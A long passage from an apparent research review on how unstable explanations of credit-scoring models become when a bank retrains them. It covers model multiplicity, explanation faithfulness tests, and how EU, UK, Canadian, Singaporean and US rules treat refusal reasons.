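| Hwang and colleagues | Seed and the settings chosen in tuning | No, in the retraining runs | No percentage for retraining |

The sharpest conflict is between Kumar's results and Lin and Wang's, because both studies used the same data. The most important feature varied among Kumar's networks but was almost always the same among Lin and Wang's boosted trees. Several differences could explain this. Kumar varied the network's design as well as its seed, and some of those networks may have predicted little better than a constant. Brunet and colleagues' comparison of seeds with wider design choices also suggests that design contributes to the variation.

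The two studies also differ on which feature matters most. The latest repayment status ranked first most often in Kumar's study, and the credit limit did in Lin and Wang's. Data preparation may explain much of this difference. Lin and Wang divided the latest repayment status into about ten indicators, which split its importance between them, but kept the credit limit as a single feature. If they had added up the importance of the indicators, the credit limit might not have ranked first. A developer can therefore change the leading reason just by encoding a feature differently, even with the same borrowers and type of model.

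The agreement Lin and Wang found may also overstate how stable individual explanations are, because they ranked features by average importance across customers. Ballegeer's and Hwang's teams measured explanations one borrower at a time. No study here reports both measures for the same set of retrained models, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from averaging.

The evidence on interpretable models is thinner than it seems. Kumar's logistic regression was stable, but the test gave it little chance to vary. Ballegeer and colleagues ran a harder test by refitting logistic regression on new samples, but their main charts average the four types of model together, so they do not show whether logistic regression was steadier than the others.

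The findings agree most on which features are likely to change rank. Features with similar contributions swap places, while a feature that contributes far more than the others tends to keep its place and one that contributes almost nothing stays near the bottom. Lin and Wang's results show this for retraining and Hwang's for explainer randomness, and it fits what Caraker and colleagues found for borrowers' age and length of credit history. For boosted trees that differ only in seed, a bank could reasonably expect the first one or two features in its overall ranking to stay the same and the third to change often. The number of reasons a refusal letter lists therefore has a large effect on how unstable they look.

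### From public datasets to a bank's portfolio

Most of these results come from a few datasets that researchers use because anyone can download them. The Taiwanese data cover six months of 2005, and 22 per cent of the customers defaulted in the following month. Give Me Some Credit comes from a 2011 competition and has ten features. German Credit has about 1,000 borrowers. Chen's mortgage data most closely resemble a current lending book, but even there the researchers built their own models.

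A bank's data could make explanations either more or less stable. With millions of accounts, the choice of training sample matters less, and Hwang's results suggest that retraining would then change explanations less. But a bank may use hundreds of features, many of them close substitutes, such as balances measured over three, six and twelve months, which gives a retrained model more ways to produce the same score. Default rates in prime lending are also often far below those in the public data, which could make explanations less stable if the number of defaulters is small. The published studies don't show which effect is largest.

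The choice of borrowers also affects these figures. Researchers average over everyone in the test data, and in Give Me Some Credit more than nine in ten of those people did not become seriously delinquent. A bank would approve most of them, so they would never receive a letter giving reasons for refusal. Refused applicants tend to have larger attributions, which may be further apart and so harder to reorder. Alice is an exception, but the 49 per cent figure for Give Me Some Credit could still be too high for refused applicants.

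The four studies in the table changed seeds, settings or samples within one pool of borrowers, and none retrained a model on a later period of lending. When a bank adds a new year of accounts, real changes in borrowers' behaviour could change the explanations more than these experiments did. To find out how much, a bank would have to refit its old model on the old data with several seeds, measure how much the explanations change, and compare that with the change after adding the new year. None of the studies describes a bank doing this.

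## Is a changed explanation a fault in the model?

Suppose a bank refits its credit model on the same data with a new random seed and finds that a third of its refusal letters would now give a different reason. Whether something has gone wrong depends on what the bank takes an explanation to be. Some researchers would say nothing has, while others would blame the conclusions the bank draws from the explanation, the way it chose the model, or its decision to use a model that needs explaining.

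### A different model, a different explanation

The simplest defence of a changed explanation is that an explanation describes one model. Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects a model's behaviour for a particular input. A faithful explanation therefore has to change if the new model treats the applicant's features differently. The scorecard with tree-chosen bands takes 12 points from the refused applicant for card balances, and the other scorecard takes none. A bank that switched from the first to the second and still cited card balances would be giving a false reason.

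This argument defends the explanation, but the difference it identifies doesn't always matter to borrowers. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) cites a pair of credit-scoring models that make identical predictions on every case, though one is explained by gender and the other by income and tax payments. If the models agree on every real borrower, they can differ only on borrowers who are not in the data, such as the artificial ones SHAP creates. The bank could truthfully say that the two models behave differently, but the difference would not have affected anyone's loan.

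The defence also fails for explainer randomness, because there the model has not changed.

### What drives default

People often read explanations as evidence about borrowers. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) show why this is risky, using 23 credit-history features from the US scoring company FICO. They shuffled one feature at a time among borrowers and measured how much each model's error rose. One was a two-layer additive model, which combines several small scores, each covering a group of related features.

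| Model | Test AUC | External risk score shuffled | Recent credit inquiries shuffled | Card balances as share of limits shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.789 | +18% | +1% | +3% |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | +2% | +2% | +23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 0.806 | +1% | +8% | 0% |

The AUCs varied by nearly 0.03 between test samples, more than they differed between models. An analyst with only the logistic regression would conclude that card use matters most of the three features, while one with only the additive model would conclude that it doesn't matter.

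Kumar and colleagues describe a similar result from Dong and Rudin's work on predicting reoffending. Among equally good models, those that relied more on race relied less on criminal history. An analyst who picked one model could report that criminal history is unimportant to reoffending when it is only unimportant to that model.

When models trained with different random seeds give different explanations, the fault lies in inferring from an explanation why people default, not in the models. A lender that uses a model only to rank applicants makes no such inference. But a validator who checks whether a model's main features fit lending experience is treating the explanation as partly about borrowers, perhaps without noticing. If the random seed determines whether a model passes that check, a pass is weak evidence that the model has found a real pattern.

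An analyst can make a safer claim by examining many models. Rudin and colleagues describe the Rashomon Importance Distribution, a method that resamples the data repeatedly, finds the good models for each sample, and records each feature's importance across them. If the importance of card use ranges from zero to high, the data do not establish how much it matters.

### Arbitrary choices

Black and colleagues object to the way lenders choose models. They argue that accuracy seemed to justify the choice because people assumed one model was the most accurate. If many models are equally accurate, accuracy can't explain why a lender used one of them rather than another on a particular person. They imagine an applicant who accepts the lender's explanation but asks why the lender didn't pick a model that would have made it easier to qualify next time. The applicant with two scorecards could ask the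 same question, since both lead to a refusal but paying down a card is probably easier than getting a mortgage or a higher income.

Collecting more records won't free lenders from having to choose among similarly accurate models. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites a proof by Paes and others that some of this multiplicity is inevitable with finite data.

Black and colleagues propose that lenders write a "meta-rule", a set of criteria beyond accuracy, with a justification for each. Their example for a loan model requires accuracy above 95 per cent, features drawn only from recent banking activity, and nearly equal true positive rates across demographic groups. The lender should also record what limited its search, such as money or staff.

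Several models may still qualify. Black and colleagues use "arbitrary" to mean a choice that nobody considered, so they accept a random choice among these models if the lender makes it deliberately and documents it. A bank could therefore meet their standard by drawing a seed at random and recording why, even though the reasons it gives applicants would still depend on the draw.

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, whose work Black and colleagues dispute, doubt that arbitrariness alone wrongs anyone. They take the most plausible complaint about arbitrariness to be that the lender used a method that serves its own aims badly. But a lender doesn't owe applicants the efficient pursuit of profit. A lender may wrong applicants if it acts on a bad reason, such as race, or breaks a commitment about its criteria. Creel and Hellman see a separate moral problem when many lenders use the same algorithm,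 or train different ones on the same data, because they may then all exclude the same people.

By that standard, a lender that picks one of two equally accurate models has hardly acted arbitrarily, since either serves its aims. Variety among lenders is even welcome, because an applicant refused by one may be accepted by another. But this benefit depends on lenders making different decisions. If five lenders all refuse an applicant and give different reasons, the applicant still has no loan and has more advice to reconcile.

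Black and colleagues reply that US credit laws seem designed to prevent careless decisions whether or not applicants can go elsewhere. Creel and Hellman interpret the duty to explain differently, as something that helps screen out forbidden reasons, lets borrowers improve their chances, and lets them correct false data. Unstable reasons can defeat the last two purposes even if applicants have no right to a non-arbitrary lender. For example, an applicant has little reason to check the card balance on file if the lender's letter cites income instead.

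### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that lenders and others should build interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Rudin and colleagues point out that a separate explanation may name factors that did not lead to the refusal of credit, or name the right factors without showing how the model used them, and the applicant cannot tell. An interpretable model's explanation comes directly from its structure.

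The additive model in the table is interpretable and had the highest AUC on FICO's data, contrary to the usual objection that simpler models are less accurate. A single decision tree with seven final groups was right about 72 per cent of the time, as were the boosted trees. FICO released the data for a competition on explaining black boxes, and according to Rudin and colleagues, the organisers thought that no accurate interpretable model existed for it.

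Rudin and colleagues attribute this to noise. When outcomes are hard to predict, complex models tend to learn chance patterns in the training data, so simpler models do about as well on new borrowers. The argument doesn't apply to copying a complex model the bank has already chosen, because a simple copy generally loses some of the original's detail. One dataset with 23 features also can't show that a bank with hundreds of features would lose nothing by using a simpler model, but it gives the bank a reason to try an interpretable model before ruling one out.

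Interpretable models have Rashomon sets too. Rudin and colleagues show 1,365 small decision trees that perform about equally well on the same criminal-justice data. The refused applicant's two scorecards are also interpretable, yet they give different reasons. A bank that replaces boosted trees with a scorecard can avoid explainer randomness and disagreements between SHAP and LIME, because staff read the reasons from the scorecard's points. But its explanations will still be unstable if it redevelops the scorecard.

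Rudin and colleagues see the variety of good models as an advantage. For some simple kinds of model, software can now list every good one. A lender could search the list for a scorecard in which, say, an extra late payment never improves the score. The lender would then choose its reasons deliberately instead of accepting whichever ones the training run produced.

### The incentive to pick a convenient explanation

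A developer can also misuse this freedom. Kumar and colleagues warn that someone with several equally accurate models could submit the one whose explanation is most likely to pass internal review, and ignore explanations that would raise questions. Some of their own networks relied most on sex, and a developer with such a network could submit a different one. Routine tuning produces several such models, and reviewers may see only the submitted one.

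Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people viewed a bail model more favourably when its explanation relied less on race and gender. This suggests that a more acceptable explanation can help a model get approved, but neither study examined a bank's internal review. Developers plausibly have an incentive to choose such explanations, but nobody has yet shown how often they act on it.

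Choosing a model partly for its explanation can be legitimate, since Black's and Rudin's teams both recommend considering how a model reaches its decisions. The choice is easier to defend if the bank wrote down its criteria before seeing the candidates and lets reviewers see the models it rejected. It also matters whether the choice changes anything for borrowers. Black and colleagues note that a developer can remove an objectionable feature and keep the same predictions by using proxies for it. For example, a model could stop using sex, which would make its explanation more acceptable, and still refuse the same women.

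### Tests of faithfulness

A reviewer might hope to settle these disputes by measuring which explanation is most faithful to the model. Shanklin and colleagues show that three established tests can disagree. They construct a model with four features and a case in which the score supporting its decision is 20. Resetting the features to a baseline value one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then compare three possible explanations of that case:

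- **Infidelity** is the average squared gap between each attribution and the fall in score when that feature is reset, so lower is better.
- **Sufficiency** is the fall in score when only the two highest-ranked features keep their values, so lower is better.
- **Comprehensiveness** is the fall in score when those two features are reset and the others keep their values, so higher is better.

| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
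|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation performs best on one test. The researchers built the example to produce this result, so it proves that such reversals can happen but not that they are common in credit models.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that requiring an explanation to be faithful is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation is meant to show. Showing that two features were enough to produce a refusal is different from showing that the refusal depended on them. The bank therefore has to justify its test by how the explanation is used.

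They apply this to a procedure that Wells Fargo researchers proposed for refusal letters. The procedure uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile, then reports the factors with the largest shares. Suppose a short credit history and high card use add 4 to the log odds of default, but only when they occur together. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the 4 equally, so credit history and card use get 2 each, and a letter with two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries.

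Yet correcting card use alone would remove the whole 4, more than correcting either of the named factors would. The letter divides responsibility reasonably but is a poor guide to what the applicant should check or change. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone also goes wrong when either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking assigns none of the penalty to either fault.

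All of these tests hold the model fixed, so an explanation can pass the bank's chosen test before and after retraining and still change completely. If the bank chooses its test after seeing the results, a developer can also use that choice to favour a convenient explanation.

### How much stability each use needs

Staff validating a model need an accurate description of that model. Running the explainer on it again should not change the result enough to affect their judgement. The explanation doesn't have to match the previous model's. But if a validator approved the old model partly because its reasons made sense, that approval doesn't apply to a new model with different reasons.

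Reasons inform an applicant only if they are true of the model that refused the application and stay useful long enough to act on. Small changes in the attributions or in the order of the reasons matter little for this purpose. It matters more if a reason disappears, and most if a feature reverses direction, so that it counts against the applicant in one model and in their favour in the next. Brunet and colleagues call such explanations contradicting.

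Suppose the scorecard with tree-chosen bands counts the refused applicant's card balances against them, so they pay the cards down from 55 to 45 per cent of their limits. By the time they reapply, the bank has switched to the scorecard with hand-chosen bands, which puts both figures in the same band, so the score does not change. The original reason was accurate, but acting on it did not help. A bank may have to accept this when new data show that borrowers have changed, but it is harder to justify when the bank has only changed the seed.

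The bank needs much more than a stable explanation to claim that a feature causes default. If one accurate model does without the feature, the data do not show that it is necessary even for prediction. Even if every accurate model relied on it, that would not establish a cause. Suppose they all rely on card balances as a share of limits. If the bank cuts customers' limits, that share rises although nobody owes any more. To find out whether the cut makes people default, the bank would have to compare those customers with similar ones whose limits it left alone.

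## What do bank supervisors outside the United States require?

None of the main texts outside the United States requires a bank to compare the reasons its model gives before and after retraining, though some address the problem more directly than SR 26-2 does. The European Central Bank (ECB) expects validators to check whether a machine-learning model's results depend on randomness in its training, and expects explanations to be robust. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has told banks that methods such as SHAP and LIME are likely to mislead them. Canada and Singapore have written broader guidelines that leave most of the detail to each institution.

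### Capital models and lending models

Many of the European rules concern models that banks use to calculate their capital requirements, a different purpose from that of the models described so far. Banks must hold a minimum amount of capital to absorb losses, and riskier loans require more of it. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank estimates its borrowers' probabilities of default itself, and a formula converts the estimates into a capital requirement. A bank that underestimates default could hold too little capital, so supervisors approve these models before banks use them. Models that banks use only to accept or refuse applicants don't go through this approval.

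The models a bank uses to calculate capital are often related to those it uses for credit approval and risk management, because EU law requires banks to use their internal ratings for all three. But in its guide to internal models, the ECB (2026) accepts that a bank may adapt the capital model for the other uses, for instance by updating it more often or adding variables. It asks banks to watch for the risks this creates.

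A bank could leave the model approved for its capital calculations unchanged while retraining an adapted copy every month to decide credit applications. The reasons given to a refused applicant would come from the copy, but the approval rules and most of what the European Central Bank has written about explanations concern the approved model.

### What the ECB expects of machine-learning models

The ECB directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. It clarified its position on machine learning when it revised its guide in July 2025 (ECB, 2025). The current version, dated 26 June 2026, keeps the section on machine learning and only removes material on an unrelated subject.

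The ECB's guide creates no legal duties of its own. According to PwC Legal's *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* (2026), the ECB has confirmed that a bank's departure from one of its guides should not by itself lead to a supervisory reaction. US supervisors have given banks a similar assurance about SR 26-2. Unlike SR 26-2, however, the ECB's guide interprets a binding law, the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation. Under that regulation, risk estimates must be "plausible and intuitive", and a third party must be able to understand and replicate how the bank assigned a borrower to a risk grade.

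The ECB uses the term "machine learning" for complex methods that are hard to explain, such as those with very many parameters. It excludes logistic regression, so its machine-learning section covers boosted trees and neural networks but not ordinary points scorecards.

The ECB expects a bank to use explanation tools when the relationship between a model's inputs and outputs is not straightforward. These tools should measure each feature's contribution across all predictions and the main features' contributions to any single prediction. The explanations should at least be "robust, accurate and actionable". The ECB uses "actionable" to mean that the person using the explanation can act on it, and gives the example of a member of staff overriding a rating. The term does not refer to steps an applicant could take to qualify next time.

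The ECB does not define "robust". An explanation that helps staff decide on an override should at least stay the same when it is computed twice for the same model. Otherwise a credit officer would check different parts of an applicant's file after each run, as would happen with Alice in Hwang's study. It is harder to argue that a robust explanation must also stay the same after retraining, because a faithful explanation has to change if the model does.

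The ECB comes closest to addressing explanation instability in its expectations for validators. They should evaluate the "stability and robustness of the outcomes" with respect to other possible approaches, the chosen settings and "the randomness of the training process". To test the effect of randomness, a validator would normally retrain the model with several seeds and compare the results.

"Outcomes" most naturally means the estimated probabilities of default, so a bank could meet this expectation without examining any explanations. Lin and Wang's 100 boosted-tree models would probably do well on such a check because their AUCs differed by less than 0.01, even though the third most important feature often changed from model to model. However, once a validator has trained the extra models, computing attributions for each takes little additional work. The ECB's guide gives the validator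 a better argument for comparing those attributions than SR 26-2 does.

**Seeds and replication.** The ECB expects a bank to document its machine-learning components well enough for someone else to replicate them. If training uses random numbers, the bank should store the seeds and, in some cases, the order of the training records. An auditor can then rebuild the model that refused a particular applicant. Checking whether another seed would have produced different reasons for the refusal requires training a second model.

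The ECB expects validators to analyse at least once a year whether a bank's explanation tools are adequate and appropriate. It also expects the bank to document the tools' weaknesses, particularly when the tools are themselves models. A euro-area bank would therefore find it hard to argue that SHAP falls outside validation, an argument that SR 26-2 leaves open. The ECB does not specify any tests for the yearly analysis, such as rerunning the explainer with new background data.

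The legal requirement that estimates be plausible and intuitive would catch only some unstable explanations. If one model relies mainly on card balances and its replacement relies mainly on income, both could pass, because a lending expert would find either one plausible. The requirement would be more useful if a feature's effect changed direction. If higher income lowers the estimated risk in one model and raises it in the next, and nothing else in the file explains the change, at least one of the two models is hard to call intuitive.

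### When a retrained model needs approval

In the EU, a bank that retrains a capital model has to classify the change under detailed rules. It needs approval for material changes but only has to notify the supervisor of others, according to *EBA Streamlines supervisory approvals for IRB model changes* (2026), a summary by the consultancy iason. The tests for classifying changes are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014).

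Some of the tests are based on risk-weighted assets, the risk-adjusted total of a bank's lending that determines its capital requirement. A change is material if it reduces the risk-weighted assets covered by the model by at least 15 per cent, or the bank's total risk-weighted assets for credit risk by at least 1.5 per cent. Other tests are qualitative, and the ECB reminds banks that a significant change in how a model ranks borrowers, or in how exposures are distributed, should count as material. Banks may not split a material change into several smaller ones.

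A large change in explanations can pass all these tests. Consider the two-feature models from earlier, where A relied mostly on card utilisation and B on card balance. The correlation between their scores is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-\operatorname{Var}(A-B)}{2\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(A)\operatorname{Var}(B)}}=\frac{0.484+0.484-0.025}{0.968}\approx 0.97$$

so the models rank borrowers almost identically, and replacing A with B would hardly alter the bank's capital. Yet the feature with the largest attribution would change for about 93 per cent of applicants. The rules are meant to protect the capital requirement, so there is no reason to expect them to detect this.

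The ECB expects banks to treat an initial switch from a largely traditional model to a mostly machine-learning one as material. A bank that replaces a scorecard with boosted trees would therefore need approval for the switch, but not necessarily for later refits. The bank's policy should set clear criteria for when an adjustment to a machine-learning technique is a change to the capital model. For market-risk models, which estimate trading losses, EU law has a separate category for maintenance, which includes keeping a model aligned with its data. That definition was not written for credit models, although refitting one on another year of records looks similar.

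The ECB is stricter about dynamic models, which adapt or recalibrate without human intervention. A bank should justify using one, monitor how it evolves, and assess whether updates could cause "unexpected or undesired changes in the logic of the internal model". Moving weight from income to card balances is arguably a change in logic even if the predictions stay the same. This is probably the strongest support in any of these texts for having banks track explanations over time. But the wording does not apply to a bank whose staff start each retraining run and approve the result, even if they retrain monthly and check only the AUC.

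#### The German consultation

Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, and its central bank, the Bundesbank, considered the classification problem several years earlier, in *Machine learning in risk models*, a July 2021 consultation paper addressed to banks and insurers. They saw no need to replace existing supervisory practice, but they treated adaptivity, meaning how often and how readily a model is refitted, as one of the characteristics that set machine learning apart.

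BaFin and the Bundesbank published the results paper, *Machine learning in risk models*, in February 2022. They thought that frequent retraining made it harder to distinguish maintenance from a model change, and that firms should justify how often they retrain. They did not set a general point at which retraining becomes a change. Having to justify the frequency could still help with explanation instability. When borrowers' behaviour changes slowly, refitting every month gives a bank's explanations more chances to change, with little gain in accuracy.

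#### Fewer changes may need approval

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for EU banks, has since proposed to narrow the definition of a material change. It published its final draft, *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026), on 30 March. According to a note by the law firm A&O Shearman, *EBA final draft RTS on changes to the internal ratings based approach* (2026), the EBA found that banks were classifying so many changes as material that supervisors were struggling to keep up. The amendments revise the qualitative criteria and the rules on notifying supervisors in advance. The ECB's June guide still refers to the 2014 regulation.

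With fewer approvals, supervisors would less often examine a retrained model before the bank uses it. The effect on oversight of explanations would be limited, because the tests for material changes do not measure whether explanations have changed. The bank's own validators were already more likely than supervisors to notice such a change.

### The UK principles

The PRA's approach differs from the ECB's in scope. The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, took effect on 17 May 2024. It applies only to banks, building societies and large investment firms with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. At a covered firm, the principles apply to every model that informs business decisions, including those used to accept or refuse credit applicants. A smaller bank without that permission could use the same boosted trees to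 decide applications without being subject to the principles, though the PRA invites such banks to apply them voluntarily.

SS1/23 is a supervisory statement, so it sets out expectations rather than binding rules. The PRA expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for its model risk framework. The PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (April 2026) added that the expectations are not conditions for approval of an internal model. The amendment did not change SS1/23's guidance on explanations.

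Britain's PRA still has several of the clauses that US regulators removed from their guidance in April. It expects a model's documentation to be detailed enough for an independent expert to understand how the model works and replicate its results. Banks should also test how sensitive a model's output is to its inputs, and verify that reports based on the output are accurate, complete and informative. The PRA's definition of model risk includes breaches of law and damage to reputation, so misleading refusal letters could count as model risk even before they cost the bank money.

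The definition of a model still includes methods based on mathematical theories, so SHAP software fits it easily. The step that converts attributions into sentences for a letter might also be covered, because the PRA asks banks to consider applying relevant parts of their framework to complex rule-based methods that have a material bearing on business decisions. A bank could reply, however, that a simple lookup table is not complex.

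The PRA defines explainability as how far people can understand a model's workings without technical language. Explainability is one factor a bank may consider when it rates a model's complexity, which affects how closely validators examine the model. The PRA expects higher model risk if people cannot easily explain a model or reproduce its results. It does not set a minimum level of explainability or specify any method.

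When a bank makes a material change to a model, such as by retraining it, the PRA expects the bank to compare the model's output before and after the change with actual outcomes. The same applies when small updates to a dynamic model add up to a material change. Like the similar test in SR 11-7, this comparison can check the model's predictions but not the reasons for them. Regular monitoring should also reaffirm the "robustness and stability of the model". A validator could interpret this as including the model's explanations, although the PRA describes it as sensitivity testing and defines sensitivity analysis in terms of the model's output.

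### The PRA's warning about SHAP and LIME

The PRA went further in October 2025, when it met the chief risk officers of 21 firms to discuss AI models under SS1/23. In its slides for the meetings, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), the PRA warned that using explanation techniques on a machine-learning model "is likely to mislead regarding importance of different features". When features are correlated, the most important ones "fluctuate in rank" and less relevant ones can move up. The slides set out the PRA's current thinking and do not create new expectations, but few supervisors have criticised explanation techniques so directly.

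The warning relied on research by two Bank of England staff, Cickovic and Serafino, who published *Explainability in machine learning* on the Bank's staff blog in June 2026. They generated artificial datasets with 50,000 records and 50 features. The features were independent in one version and correlated in the other, mostly weakly, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, so they knew each feature's true importance.

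The researchers fitted four models to each dataset: linear regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network. They then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two methods that describe the whole model, partial dependence plots and permutation importance. Partial dependence plots show how the average prediction changes with one feature. Permutation importance is the shuffling test that Rudin and colleagues applied to FICO's data. The researchers repeated this 500 times and compared each ranking with the true one, using a coefficient that equals 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated.

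Cickovic and Serafino found coefficients close to 1 when the features were independent. With correlated features, the median coefficients typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and the results varied widely between runs. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten. They concluded that the methods become unreliable under realistic conditions.

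The experiment gives good reason not to treat an explanation as evidence of what causes default. It is weaker evidence that the explanations misdescribe the models, because the researchers compared the explanations with the process that generated the data, not with how each fitted model behaves. If a random forest uses one feature as a stand-in for another, an accurate explanation of the forest should rank the stand-in highly.

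A table in the PRA slides suggests that this happened. It lists the top ten features for each combination of model and method in one example. For the random forest, all four methods put the same three features at the top, and their true ranks were 4th, 10th and 35th. For linear regression, all four put the two truly most important features in the first two places. If the explanation methods were the main problem, they should have struggled with the regression too, so it seems more likely that the forest really did rely on the 35th feature. The methods probably added some error of their own for the neural network, where only one feature made the top three under all four methods.

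A better explanation method would still show that the random forest relies on the 35th feature, so a bank responding to the warning would have to change the model or its features to get a different result. The PRA makes a related suggestion, that simpler or more established techniques may be more appropriate when machine learning improves performance only slightly.

In the slides, the PRA also suggests that banks track the small changes that accumulate as a model is retrained, so that its behaviour does not drift without oversight. It adds that checking a dynamic model every six months may not be enough. The PRA's examples concern performance and risk appetite, though "behaviour" could also include the reasons given for a model's decisions.

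At the end of the meetings the PRA asked what further guidance firms needed. At a separate set of Bank of England roundtables, most participants saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules, according to a letter to the Chancellor from Sarah Breeden and Sam Woods, the deputy governors responsible for financial stability and for the PRA. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants said that the principles-based approach gave them enough room to innovate. Firms have an interest in keeping that room, but the approach leaves them with an unresolved problem, because SS1/23 encourages them to consider explainability while the PRA doubts the most common ways of achieving it.

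### Canada and Singapore

Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published the final version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including banks and insurers. The guideline is not legislation, but OSFI uses it to supervise institutions. It covers more than capital models, unlike the ECB's guide, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning.

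OSFI expects institutions to rate the risk of each model and to match their controls to the rating. The rating can reflect a model's complexity, autonomy and effect on customers, so an automated lending model would receive a fairly high risk rating. OSFI recognises that AI models can be hard to explain and that some reset their own parameters, but it does not set a test for how stable a model's explanations should be when its parameters change.

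The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) began consulting on proposed guidelines for AI risk management in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions, in proportion to their size and use of AI, and would cover generative AI, which SR 26-2 excludes. Breaking MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS can consider it when assessing an institution's risk.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed that institutions keep an inventory of their AI systems, assess how much each one matters, and apply controls from development through retirement. The controls cover explainability, testing, monitoring and changes to the system. MAS did not propose requiring banks to check a model's explanations whenever they change the model, though a bank could combine the controls in this way.

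### Stability and explainability as separate criteria

In a 2020 discussion paper on the governance of AI in finance, the French supervisor, the ACPR, proposed four criteria for evaluating an algorithm: data management, performance, stability and explainability. The paper was meant to start a consultation and imposed no duties.

The ACPR described retraining as a source of instability, alongside changes in the data over time and poor performance on unfamiliar cases. A bank may retrain a model to correct for changes in its borrowers, but successive versions can then treat the same application differently. The ACPR also proposed four levels of explainability, from observing what an algorithm does to replicating its behaviour in full, and suggested choosing the level according to the audience and the risk.

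Separating stability from explainability is useful because a model can be easy to explain and still change a great deal when the bank retrains it, as with Poretschkin's two scorecards. But separate tests can miss unstable explanations. A bank could test stability by checking that predictions change little after retraining, test explainability by examining the current model, and pass both tests even though the reasons in a third of its refusal letters change.

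"Managing explanations", a September 2025 paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, which helps supervisors worldwide, found that few national authorities had issued specific guidance on explaining AI models. The guidance that existed tended to focus on models used for regulatory purposes. Many supervisors instead relied on general requirements for documentation, validation and monitoring, which may be hard to meet with complex models.

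The paper lists instability among the weaknesses of explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME, along with inaccuracy and the lack of accepted measures for judging an explanation. This criticism is mainly of the methods, and it doesn't cover cases where a method works as intended but the reasons it gives change because the model has changed.

The institute's proposals are more permissive than the PRA's warning might suggest. Under them, supervisors could let banks use complex models that are hard to explain if the models perform better and the banks have adequate safeguards. When banks use such models to calculate capital requirements, supervisors could restrict them to certain types of risk or lending, or set a floor so that a model cannot reduce the requirement too far.

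A capital floor works because it limits the damage from a model that nobody fully understands. Refusal letters have no obvious equivalent, since a bank can't make up for a misleading reason by adding a margin of safety. Restrictions on where a bank uses hard-to-explain models would be easier to apply to them. For example, a bank could use boosted trees to detect fraud and keep an interpretable model for decisions it has to explain to applicants.

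### How the texts compare

The EU's AI Act and data protection law also affect lending decisions, but they are separate from the supervisory texts below.

| Text | Legal force | Scope | Explanation | Stability, retraining and randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (US) | Guidance, not enforceable | Mainly banks above $30 billion; excludes generative and agentic AI | Suggests "interpretability measures" for some models | Review depends partly on how often and how far a model changes; nothing on randomness |
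| ECB guide | Interprets binding EU law | Capital models at the largest euro-area banks | Should be "robust, accurate and actionable" | Validators check the effect of training randomness on outcomes; banks store seeds |
| EU model-change rules | Binding | IRB capital models | No test of explanations | Material changes need approval; the tests cover capital, ranking and the distribution of exposures |
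| PRA's SS1/23 (UK) | Supervisory expectations | All models at firms with internal model approval | A factor in rating complexity | Compare outputs before and after material changes; hard-to-reproduce results raise model risk |
| E-23 (Canada) | Guideline, in force May 2027 | All models at federally regulated institutions | Depends on risk | Covers models that reset their own parameters; no test for explanations |
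| MAS guidelines (Singapore) | Proposed November 2025; a breach would not be an offence | AI at all financial institutions | Depends on risk | Covers monitoring and changes; no test for explanations |

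## Must the reasons given to a refused applicant survive retraining?

US credit law does not require the reasons for a refusal to stay the same after a bank retrains its model. The reasons must be true of the model that refused the applicant, so they sometimes have to change when the model does. EU law appears to work the same way. Neither protects an applicant who spends a year acting on a reason that no longer applies under the bank's next model, and most proposals to address this come from researchers.

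### What a US notice has to contain

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender that refuses an applicant must give specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB's official commentary, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that used a scoring system may list only factors the system scored, and may not leave out any that was a principal reason. It must give the actual reason even when the applicant can't see how that factor, the age of a car in the commentary's example, relates to creditworthiness.

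The lender doesn't have to give a fixed number of reasons, though according to the commentary more than four are unlikely to help. It also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. Wording this brief can hide unstable explanations. If one model penalises people for moving recently and the next penalises them for living at the same address for a long time, both letters will cite length of residence.

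Some reasons do not depend on the model. If a bank automatically refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy, it must give the bankruptcy as the reason, even after retraining. A separate law requires the bank to list up to four key factors behind any credit score it used, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. That list does not replace the bank's own reasons, so an applicant can receive two lists. Retraining the bank's own model can change only the list of the bank's own reasons.

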